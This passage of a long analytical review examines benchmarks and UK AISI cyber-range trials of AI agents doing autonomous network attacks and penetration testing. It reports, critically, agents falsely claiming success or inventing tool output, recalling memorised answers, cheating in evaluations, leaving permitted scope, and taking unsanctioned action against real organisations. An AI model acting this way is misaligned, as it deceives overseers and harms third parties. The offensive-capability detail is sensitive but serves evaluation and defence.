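| VulnBot | 6% |
| PentestAgent | 3% |
| Pipeline with the correct list of weaknesses | 50% |
| Pipeline with the correct list and filtering | 53% |
| Pipeline with the correct list, filtering and ranking | 67% |

Yang and colleagues say that supplying the correct ranking brought the largest improvement, but by their figures it added 14 percentage points, while supplying the correct list of weaknesses added 19. Finding the weaknesses therefore seems to have been at least as large an obstacle as choosing among them. The exact gains are uncertain, partly because there were only 12 targets, each worth about eight points. The paper's figures also conflict. Its counts of the targets each version solved every time or some of the time imply at least 56%,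 58% and 72%, instead of the reported 50%, 53% and 67%.

One target, for example, had a hidden page whose address appeared only in the source code of another page. The pipeline found it because weakness gathering required the model to examine everything available. PentestGPT found it after a lot of unrelated probing, and PentestAgent, which went through common types of flaw, never found it.

Multiplying the stage scores can underestimate how often a whole test succeeds. GPT-4o scored 0.39 for gathering, 0.65 for filtering, 0.27 for ranking and 0.27 for generation. The product is about 2%, but the pipeline succeeded fifteen times as often. The scores measure agreement with the experts, and an attack can succeed without much agreement. A model that misses half the list may still find the one weakness it needs, and the pipeline could revise an exploit after an error.

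Other benchmarks also show that agents do much better on part of a job than on the whole. In *AutoPenBench* (2024), Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues report that an agent running on GPT-4o was consistently good at network discovery but completed only 27% of 22 practice tasks. On the tasks it failed, it made 40% of the possible progress on average. In a 2024 experiment cited by He and colleagues, GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their published descriptions and 7% when it did not. In another benchmark, agents repaired 82.3% of flaws that somebody had already found, but succeeded in only 7.6% of cases when they had to find, demonstrate and repair the flaw themselves.

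### The arithmetic of chained steps

The common argument that small errors ruin long attacks assumes that each step succeeds independently with probability p, so all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. In the simulated network mentioned earlier, where the agent must reach a protected database, n is 32.

| Success at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 32 steps | 32 steps with one retry each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
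| 80% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 19% | 92% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 52% | 99% |

An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps would complete fewer than one attack in five. Raising its accuracy to 98% brings that to about half. Giving the 95% agent one independent retry per step helps far more, because a step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens once in 400 steps instead of once in 20. To match that without retries, the agent would need to get 99.75% of steps right the first time.

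However, real steps are not independent. For one thing, they differ in difficulty. An average success rate of 97% could come from 31 steps that always succeed and one that always fails. The formula predicts that more than a third of such attacks would succeed, but none would. PentestEval includes a target like this, with an unpublished flaw that no model found.

Dependence between steps can also make the formula underestimate how often an agent completes an attack. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of the networks and 90% of steps right on the others. Its average is still 95%, but it completes 52% of 32-step attacks instead of the 19% the formula predicts, and nearly all of those are on the easier networks.

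Retries are not independent either. A model that misreads a version range will probably misread it again if it works from the same notes. If half of the failures in the 95% case are errors the agent would repeat every time, no number of retries can raise its success rate over 32 steps above 44%. The limit is the same if the agent fails to detect half of its failures, because it won't retry those steps. Some failures also make the next attempt harder, for example by locking an account.

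Recovery means noticing that a step failed, working out why and changing something before trying again. Sometimes it means taking another route, which a chain of fixed steps leaves out. An agent that recovers reliably can make quite a few mistakes and still complete the test, but without that ability it has to be almost perfect at every step.

PentestEval's evidence on exploit revision is encouraging but narrow. Models scored best at this stage, repairing about 60% of 36 faulty scripts and commands within five attempts. All 36 had syntax errors, so the model always received an error message. Yang and colleagues did not test whether a model could repair an exploit that ran normally but achieved nothing.

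Reports from real intrusions fit the same pattern. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes an agent in a cloud intrusion that corrected a batch of rejected requests in about 28 seconds. By contrast, IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describes agents in a cryptocurrency campaign that sometimes mistook a successful server reply for a successful theft.

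### What the reviewers did

Four reviews from 2026 summarize the research, and some are better evidence than others. Help Net Security's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, from 2 December, describes one by five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino. They examined 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026, found in two publishers' databases and on a preprint server. They used ChatGPT to help choose search terms, find and screen candidates, and extract data, while people checked its work and made the final decisions. They did not keep their exact queries, the number of results from each source, or full records of what they excluded and where they disagreed, so nobody can repeat the search or tell whether it missed studies that would have changed the findings.

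For their July 2026 survey, He and colleagues searched four sources for work up to June and published their search terms and inclusion criteria. They also followed references forwards and backwards, and ended up with 81 papers, about 42% of them preprints. Two of the researchers labelled every paper independently and then resolved their disagreements. Their method is easier to check than that of the California reviewers, but it missed at least one important study that the California reviewers included, the live university test by Lin and colleagues.

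*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider field that also includes repairing code and responding to attacks. It reviews 100 papers published up to March 2026, all of them peer-reviewed. Requiring peer review filters out some weak studies, but it also makes the evidence older, because a paper spends months in review after the experiments are finished.

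Besides reviewing papers, Peng and colleagues (April 2026) ran 13 open-source systems and two general-purpose coding agents on the same set of web puzzles, all with the same DeepSeek model. They repeated some of the runs with other models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. More than 15 researchers spent four months reading over 1,500 logs by hand. The other three reviews offer nothing comparable on why agents fail, although Peng's results too come only from puzzles.

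One of the puzzles required an agent to combine several weaknesses. Only 16.7% of attempts succeeded, and the rest failed because the agent did not find all the weaknesses or could not combine them. On another puzzle, based on a published flaw, about 57% of attempts identified the flaw but failed to build a working attack from it. The percentages are consistent with 5 and 17 out of 30 attempts. Each result comes from a single puzzle, so neither is a general rate for that kind of attack.

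PentestEval argues that software must force a model through the stages in order, because GPT-4o skipped some when left to plan for itself. Yet the paper's fixed pipeline did no better than the automated PentestGPT, which planned its own attack. The experiments by Peng and colleagues also cast doubt on the argument. The two coding agents they tested scored 72 and 69 with little more than a short prompt, ahead of most of the 13 specialised systems. Three of the six best systems on easy and medium puzzles used a single agent. The newer models may have needed less supervision than GPT-4o.

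### The failures on which they agree

The California reviewers found the same faults across studies. Agents work from stale information, attribute facts to the wrong machine or account, and take plausible output as proof that an action worked. They repeat probes they have already run, recover badly from failures, and pass their errors on to other agents. The reviews don't all measure these faults, but each fault appears in more than one body of work.

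Outdated and misfiled information does the most harm when an agent moves between machines. The California reviewers trace most failures of lateral movement to outdated information about the network, such as expired passwords or routes that no longer matched. They recommend that an agent's record of each password also show its owner, its expiry date and the machines on which the agent may use it. Listing the permitted machines would help keep the agent within scope and its plan accurate.

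Peng et al. have the best figures on plausible but false output. Of their 13 systems, 8 claimed at least once to have found the hidden string when they had not. Switching to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, did not stop the false claims. He et al. describe a more extreme form, in which a model invents the output of a tool it never ran and continues as though the result were real.

Repeated probes and poor recovery often go together. He et al. note that early systems responded to a failure by running much the same command again, without diagnosing the failure. VulnBot improved on this by separating tool errors, such as a badly formed command, from errors of strategy and handling each differently. In its designers' experiments, about 20% of failures came from running tools incorrectly.

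Errors also spread when one part of a system relies on another. Peng and colleagues found several systems in which poor handling of shared memory cancelled the benefit of having more than one agent. They also removed the knowledge base, a library of security information that the agent can search, from six systems. Three improved markedly, one of them from a score of 42 to 57. The agents had retrieved instructions for a different kind of target and followed them.

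Agreement among the reviewers is weaker confirmation than it looks because, between them, they count the same few experiments several times. He and colleagues include both PentestEval and the work of Peng and colleagues among their 81 papers, and the California reviewers also cite PentestEval. Gelei Deng, who led the work on PentestGPT, co-authored both PentestEval and the survey by He and colleagues. The best-supported faults are those found in separate sets of logs. They include false claims of success, which Peng and colleagues observed directly, and lost information, which Deng and colleagues found in their own 200 failed runs.

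### What puzzles leave out

Capture-the-flag tasks are popular because a computer can mark them and many teams can run the same ones. But the agent doesn't have to find its target, and nobody is defending the machine. He and colleagues therefore think that scores on these tasks may overstate how well agents would do in a real test. In one benchmark they cite, some of the web applications were behind a protective filter, and no agent ever got past it.

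Agents can also score higher by remembering answers, since competitors publish solutions that end up in training data. A survey by He and colleagues describes CTFusion, an experiment in which researchers ran the same agent on old puzzles and in live competitions. They identified 71 cases in which the agent had recalled the hidden string instead of solving the puzzle. Excluding those cases lowered the average success rate by either 29% or 29 percentage points; the survey gives both figures. Some developers deliberately train models on published solutions. One team used 6,188 solutions from 543 competitions, and its model gained 13 percentage points on three standard sets of puzzles. Some of that gain could come from familiarity with the format, especially where training and test puzzles come from the same events.

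Memorisation can't explain every success, though. A system called STRIATUM-CTF finished first of 22 teams in a live university competition. Puzzles can also be harder than a real network, because their designers usually leave one intended way in, whereas a neglected company network may have several unintended ones. Puzzle scores can therefore overstate or understate an agent's ability on a real network, and they are very weak evidence of whether it would cover the whole network.

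The choice of targets can affect an agent's score more than the quality of the agent does. PentestAgent succeeded on 74% of the 67 targets in its designers' own benchmark, 9% of the competition tasks that Wang, Zhang and colleagues used, and 3% of the runs in PentestEval. A paper by He and colleagues reports 21% for PentestAgent on *AutoPenBench* and the same 21% for the agent that came with that benchmark, so they may have confused the two. The comparison is rough because the models differed between some of these tests, but no plausible difference between models would make the 74% a general measure of ability.

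A single run is a poor guide to an agent's ability, even when the target stays the same. In one study that He and colleagues cite, each agent attacked the same scenario 100 times, and success rates ranged from 25% to 85%. He and colleagues treat this range as evidence that results vary between runs, but it mostly shows that the agents differed from one another. Each agent's own success rate is better evidence of variation between runs. If an agent succeeds half the time, a single run will make it look much better or much worse than it is.

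Nie and colleagues raise a different objection to every benchmark that marks only the outcome. An agent gets full marks even if it reached the goal by leaving its permitted scope, or guessed correctly from evidence that did not support the guess. The network's owner would want to know about either, because leaving the scope could cause legal trouble and an unsupported guess is unlikely to work on the next network.

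### Whether the reviewers' picture is still accurate

The California reviewers conclude that most of the evidence comes from puzzles, deliberately vulnerable applications, laboratories and cyber ranges. The table of 81 papers in the survey by He and colleagues supports this conclusion. It marks only six papers as having used a live company or cloud target, and that count is too high, because one of the six tested a planner that used no language model and another attacked a honeypot, a decoy machine meant to attract intruders. He and colleagues describe only one of the six, the study by Happe and colleagues, as a test of a real company's network. Adding the university test that the survey missed does not change the proportions much.

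They are also right that cloud systems have had little direct testing. In a cloud service, access depends heavily on the permissions attached to accounts and programs, and an agent may be able to reach sensitive data without breaking into any machine. PentestEval acknowledges that it leaves out the cloud. The planner in the survey's table did run on rented cloud machines, but it looked for ways to gain administrator rights on each one, which is much the same problem as on an office machine. Laboratory results can't show whether agents would do well or badly against cloud permissions.

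The delay in publication is the most serious problem for anyone who wants to know what agents can do now. PentestEval appeared in December 2025, but every whole attack in it ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. When Help Net Security repeated the 31% figure a year later, GPT-4o was two and a half years old. The nine models in the stage tests ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) to GPT-OSS-120b (August 2025), and included Claude 3.7 (February 2025). By September 2026, Lovelace and colleagues had published tests of a newer PentestGPT running on Claude Opus 4.8.

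In the survey by He and colleagues, the average of the best scores on new benchmarks fell from 30% in 2023 to 25% in 2024 and below 15% in 2025 and 2026. Models improved over that time, but the benchmarks became harder, and the 2023 figure comes from only one benchmark. The survey also describes long attacks across realistic company networks as "largely unsolved", but it reports that Incalmo succeeded in 37 of 40 environments, and newer models have since gone further on simulated company networks.

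PentestEval's low scores for ranking weaknesses are probably among the most outdated results, because later models usually reason step by step without being told to. When Yang and colleagues gave models that instruction, DeepSeek-R1's score rose by 0.23 to 0.55 and Claude 3.7's rose by 0.20 to 0.48, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's barely changed. False claims of success have persisted longer. Peng and colleagues still found them with Claude Opus 4.6, which was about two months old when they published.

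## Trials on simulated company networks

A cyber range tests much of what capture-the-flag puzzles leave out. It contains several machines, so an agent has to find its targets, remember the passwords and routes it discovers, and move from one machine to the next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, began with capture-the-flag puzzles and then built ranges. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the puzzles were too simple and poorly represented how defenders monitor a network. In March 2026, no model had completed either of AISI's first two ranges. By December, two models had completed a much harder one in every uninterrupted run.

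### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a small company network with weak security. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps (the ones used in the arithmetic above), from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In the second range, Cooling Tower, the agent has to carry out a seven-step attack on an industrial site, which has both ordinary IT systems and systems that control machinery.

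AISI records how many steps each run completes and whether it reaches the end. Unlike pass-or-fail benchmarks, this milestone scoring measures partial progress, though only roughly, because the steps differ in length and difficulty.

None of the first seven models AISI tested on the two ranges completed The Last Ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

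The average of 22 steps overstates how far the failed runs got, because three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps. The seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 managed. They still got further than the formula for chained steps predicts. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a 30% completion rate would mean that the agent gets 96.3% of steps right, and its failed runs would stop after about 12 steps on average. So the harder steps were probably in the second half of the attack.

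Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so the result is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

A month later, AISI tested a later version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. By the same formula, going from 3 to 6 completions in 10 on The Last Ones requires the success rate per step to rise only from 96.3% to 98.4%.

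OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI saw the result as part of a broader trend in which models get better at attacking networks as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. If that is right, these scores can keep rising even if developers don't train models on security.

### What a larger token budget buys

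In the early range tests, the average number of completed steps rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the token budget:

Steps = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Here b is the number of steps gained each time the budget grows tenfold. Suppose an agent completes 4 steps on 1 million tokens and 10 steps on 10 million. On this line it would complete 16 steps on 100 million. The first six extra steps take 9 million more tokens, and the next six take 90 million more. Each further step takes more tokens than the last, but progress does not stop at any particular budget. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

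AISI says that many earlier models soon stopped benefiting from more tokens because they lost track of the state of the attack, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly. Extra budget mostly made their failures more expensive. This has changed since November 2025. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger, which suggests that newer agents repeat their errors less and recover better.

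These curves are less certain at the right-hand end. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 from there to 100 million, so one lucky run can raise the average substantially in that range.

AISI later raised the budgets in several other fields, including software engineering, mathematics and healthcare, and concluded that tests with a fixed budget can underestimate what agents can do. Newer models scored worse than their predecessors on about 10 to 30 percent of tasks, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. AISI wants evaluators to plot capability against the amount of computing used instead of reporting a single score.

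This gives a network's owner another reason to distrust a clean result. An agent that found nothing with 10 million tokens might have found a way in with 50 million, so the report of an unsupervised test should state the token budget and whether the agent used all of it.

### Time horizons

AISI had only two ranges in spring 2026, too few to show a trend. To track progress, it uses a larger set of self-contained security tasks and calculates a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability.

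AISI first works out how long each task would take an expert, by timing people on over a third of the tasks and relying on expert estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on all the tasks and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. This is the expert's time, not the agent's, and the agent can't necessarily do everything an expert can do in 16 minutes. Models fail at some tasks that people find quick, though they also easily complete some that people find hard.

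The trend is an exponential curve through the best models at each date:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated d at 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and to more than an hour and a half at the faster one.

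Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump, because the tasks had become too easy. The longest takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt and the sixth as consistently once AISI removed the token cap.

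That cap is 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the largest budget on the ranges. AISI keeps it low so that results from different years are comparable, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The newest models also gain the most from extra tokens, so the budget affects the measured doubling time for cyber capability as well as the scores.

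Two checks do support the estimate. With any one model left out, the doubling time before Mythos Preview stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. Because METR uses different tasks, this agreement is stronger evidence than a second analysis of AISI's own data would be.

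An 80% success rate is a more useful standard for a network owner than the 50% that such studies often use, but it applies to separate tasks. A security test requires a series of such tasks, and the time horizon doesn't measure whether the agent chose the right ones.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy. Unlike the earlier ones, it has no planted route to the goal. AISI spent five months on it with help from SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture.

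Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network is divided into three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate systems, management, and research and development. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and a forest is a self-contained installation of it with its own administrators. Administrators do privileged work from a dedicated workstation. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which detects and blocks attacks on individual machines, runs automatically.

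The agent began on an attacking machine connected to the network, with no account on the company's systems. It had to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research domain. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and this kind can be used in place of the password, so whoever holds it controls the Windows machines in that domain. AISI gave the models this objective but no hints about how to achieve it.

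| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

All three are OpenAI models. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, which ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, at roughly $2.30 per million.

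GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took three times as long. Several headlines put the time at five hours, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives that figure as the time the model needed, although it comes from the fastest run.

The models attacked the network by doing security research. They formed hypotheses about how its services worked, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. They used their knowledge of network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any earlier range. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

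Zero Energy had no planted route, so AISI did not know in advance, as a puzzle designer would, that it could be solved. The agents found a way into a network that its builders believed they had secured, which is close to what an owner wants from a penetration tester. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, that model's failures might have looked like evidence that the network was secure.

Scoring still depended only on whether the agent reached the goal. An agent can obtain a correct hash by cheating, and AISI had reported in July that it found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

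The agents worked without human help. AISI separately monitored their actions to keep them within the limits of the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. AISI also disabled internet access, which it had allowed in an earlier set of 122 range runs. During those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real organisations.

### How far Zero Energy resembles a real network

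The most awkward caveat is that a misconfigured router in the range let the agents send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected internal services and the domain controllers (the servers that check logins) without first breaking into any outward-facing machine. AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise", although the agents still had no login credentials.

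The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could have broken in from outside. It is still good evidence of what they can do from inside, where many real tests start, as the one in the invented firm did. The agents exploited a misconfiguration that the range's builders and reviewers had missed during five months of work, and penetration tests are meant to catch this kind of weakness. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test agents from starting positions both outside and inside the network.

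Other gaps made the machines themselves easier to attack. AISI had switched off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they did not work well in a simulation. Credential Guard makes stored login secrets harder to steal. Its absence therefore matters when an attack's goal is a credential, though how much depends on the attack route. The machines also had no security updates issued from September 2026 onwards.

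The range was also unlike most companies' networks. It was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas AISI notes that most organisations rely on cloud services to manage identities. It had no real users and none of the old, forgotten systems that accumulate in a working organisation. Their absence can make a network harder to attack, because such systems are often the weakest part and users make mistakes that an attacker can exploit. The trial did not test the different skills needed to attack a cloud service.

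Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. He also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own. He bases this judgement on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, and no trial has measured what share of networks the models could break into. Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

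AISI disabled the models' safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. Safeguards on closed models offer limited protection, however, because AISI found that two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027.

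AISI thinks that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved the results, and calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". They are a floor for the models' ability on this range, but not necessarily for how they would do on a real network, because the router error and the missing protections helped them.

### What ten or twelve runs can establish

An agent that succeeds in 12 runs out of 12 does not necessarily succeed every time. The usual way to express the uncertainty is an exact 95% confidence interval, which gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower end is the rate p at which such a perfect record would happen by luck only 2.5% of the time:

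p¹² = 0.025, so p = 0.74

An agent that fails one run in four could therefore have produced GPT-6.2 Astra's record, though it would have needed some luck. The same method gives these intervals for the other trials:

| Model and range | Successful runs | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
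| Newer Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

Excluding GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run is fair if the fault was unrelated to the agent. Counting the run as a failure would lower the bottom of that interval from 72% to 62%.

Ten runs are too few to rank models that perform at a similar level. The older version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of its ten runs, and the newer version in six. If the two were equally good and had nine successes between them, a split at least this uneven would occur 37% of the time. The same calculation applies to GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the older one had not, and this is better evidence that it had improved.

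The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models is unlikely to be due to chance. If there were no real difference between Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, the probability that all three failures would be Sol's and all twelve successes Astra's would be 1 in 455, even if Sol had made only three attempts.

These intervals describe how often an agent would succeed if AISI ran it again on the same range. They do not cover a change of network, and twelve runs on Zero Energy test only one network. An owner deciding whether to rely on an agent wants to know how it would do on a network where nobody has tried it, and one run on each of twelve different networks would be far more informative about that. Repeated success also does not show that an agent finds the same weaknesses each time. Twelve runs could reach the same hash by different routes, and a report written after any one of them would then leave out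 weaknesses that the others had used.

### Irregular's results for the same model

Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra and reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with AISI's. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular judges that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems because it consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses across a range of targets. But it did not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

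The evaluation, called FrontierCyber, includes short tests of single skills, which Irregular calls atomic challenges. Its other benchmark, CyScenarioBench, uses longer scenarios, and GPT-6 Astra solved one that had defeated every earlier OpenAI model. The average success rates on the atomic challenges were closer together:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
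| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

High scores on short tests do not reliably predict success in whole attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 94% of the network attack challenges but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra, which scored only six points higher on the challenges, completed every uninterrupted run. PentestEval's stage scores were also a poor guide to performance in whole attacks.

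Much of the apparent conflict comes from the word "hardened". Zero Energy had strong access controls and encrypted traffic, but it was not hardened in every respect, since Credential Guard was off, security updates were missing and a router was faulty. An attacker on a network also needs only one weak point among many machines and services. Irregular's finding covers a variety of targets, and the company reports failure only against the fully hardened ones. A model could easily defeat AISI's network and still fail against those.

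OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives two ways for a model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. The first is to develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems. The second is to devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI's researchers said that their findings supported the Critical rating for both Astra models, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). Zero Energy closely resembles the second condition. It does not measure how many real critical systems the models could attack, and the failures against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests are a reason not to assume that the number is large.

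Irregular's evasion scores may be the most informative of the three. They hardly changed between the two models, so GPT-6 Astra's large improvement must have come mostly from finding and combining weaknesses, which Zero Energy also identified as the difficult part. The agents had to hide only from automatic endpoint protection, not from human defenders.

### Trials with active defenders

On a real network, people or programs may respond during an attack by disabling an account, isolating a machine or closing the service the intruder used to get in. The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and AISI did not penalise an agent for actions that would have set off alarms. After the Mythos Preview tests, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy had automatic endpoint protection, but no security team and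 no person or AI system to respond to incidents.

Defenders' responses could set an agent back more than security barriers it has not yet reached. If defenders reset a password or isolate a machine, they make the agent's campaign state wrong, and outdated records were among the faults that the reviewers found most often. The median run on Zero Energy also lasted 15 hours, which would have given a security team time to notice something. On the other hand, agents that test their own hypotheses and adapt to unfamiliar problems might recover from a closed route better than earlier agents would. It is impossible to tell from AISI's ranges which effect would be stronger, and Haigh likewise said that the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

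Alias Robotics, the company behind the CAI scaffold, has tried an automated defender that closed ports and changed network rules during attacks. The company's *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success rates were then between 0% and 55%. It claims that the defender stopped every attack in several "military-grade" configurations.

These figures come from an article that promotes the company's own technology, and they are hard to interpret. A fall in the attackers' success rate to 55% would be impressive from 100% but trivial from 60%. The range from 0% to 55% is also so wide that the result must depend heavily on the configuration. A defender allowed to close anything can easily stop every attack, but closing a port on a working network can lock out the staff who use the service behind it. A trial therefore has to measure how much the defence disrupts their work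 as well as how many attacks it stops.

A more convincing trial would run the same agent on the same network with and without a defender, keep ordinary users at work throughout, and record how long the agent went unnoticed. The defenders would need to include people, who can recognise patterns that no automatic rule describes. The trial should also check the agent's final report. If defenders stop the agent halfway through, it should tell the owner and not list the machines it never reached as secure.

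## Experiments on whether agents can confirm their own findings

On Zero Energy, AISI could check the password hash an agent submitted against the real one. The owner of an ordinary network has nothing to check a finding against, so the agent, or someone who checks its work, has to decide whether each reported weakness is real. That takes a different skill from attacking, because an attack that changes or reveals something on the target succeeds even if the agent misunderstands the result. To confirm a weakness, the agent has to work out what an output proves and what else could have produced it.

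An agent learns about its target only through outputs, which can mislead it even when nobody intends them to. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe an automated test that reported many successful attacks on a chatbot. Most of the chatbot's replies were refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase, and the scoring software had counted the phrase as a sign of success. Similarly, one wrong login setting can leave a web scanner logged out for a whole run, and its results will look normal even though they omit every page behind the login. A defender can also falsify outputs, and two experiments from the second half of 2026 tested how agents cope when this happens.

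### When a successful attack looks like a failure

*ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) put a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between the agent and a deliberately insecure web shop. Every request reached the shop unchanged and the shop carried it out, so the weakness was real in every run. In half the runs, the proxy altered certain responses before the agent saw them. Each of these runs was paired with one that had the same model, instructions and budget but unaltered responses. Five models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Qwen3.7-Max, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from Chinese developers) each completed 15 pairs for each of three weaknesses, or 450 runs in all. All the models ran in Claude Code and were told to treat whatever the target returned as untrusted evidence.

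One weakness was SQL injection, in which text typed into a form reaches the database as a command. The proxy responded to recognised forms of this attack with a failed login or an empty search result, but at least one other form still returned true evidence. Another weakness let one customer read another customer's shopping basket. The first two times the agent did this, the proxy showed an empty basket that looked like the agent's own, but the third time it showed the real one. In the remaining case, the shop's login token contained a password hash. The proxy removed the hash from the first token only, so the agent could find it by logging in again.

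Chen and colleagues counted a weakness as verified if the evidence appeared in the run, the final report stated the finding, and the record of the run supported it.

| Weakness | Verified with unaltered responses | Verified with altered responses |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping basket | 45% | 40% |
| Login token | 84% | 59% |
| SQL injection | 44% | 0% |

No model verified the SQL injection in any of the 75 altered runs, although each had done so in 27% to 60% of its unaltered ones. The median altered run contained 14 more actions and 9 more repetitions than its unaltered partner, so the agents did not give up early. In 19 of the 75 altered runs, the agent tried a different kind of input, another part of the shop or an independent cross-check, but none of these produced proof. A long log of attempts is therefore poor evidence that an agent has checked something properly. Chen and colleagues also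 ran 18 extra pairs with twice the time. The agents reported an SQL injection in 16 of the unaltered runs and in none of the altered ones, with a few reports too unclear to classify.

The agents were much better at reporting evidence than at recovering it. In the altered token runs, they recovered the hash in 45 of 75 and included it in a supported report in 44 of those. GPT-5.5 fell the most on the token weakness, from 73% to 20%. GLM-5.2 did slightly better on both the token and the basket when the proxy altered responses, but this is probably chance because each percentage for a single model is based on 15 runs.

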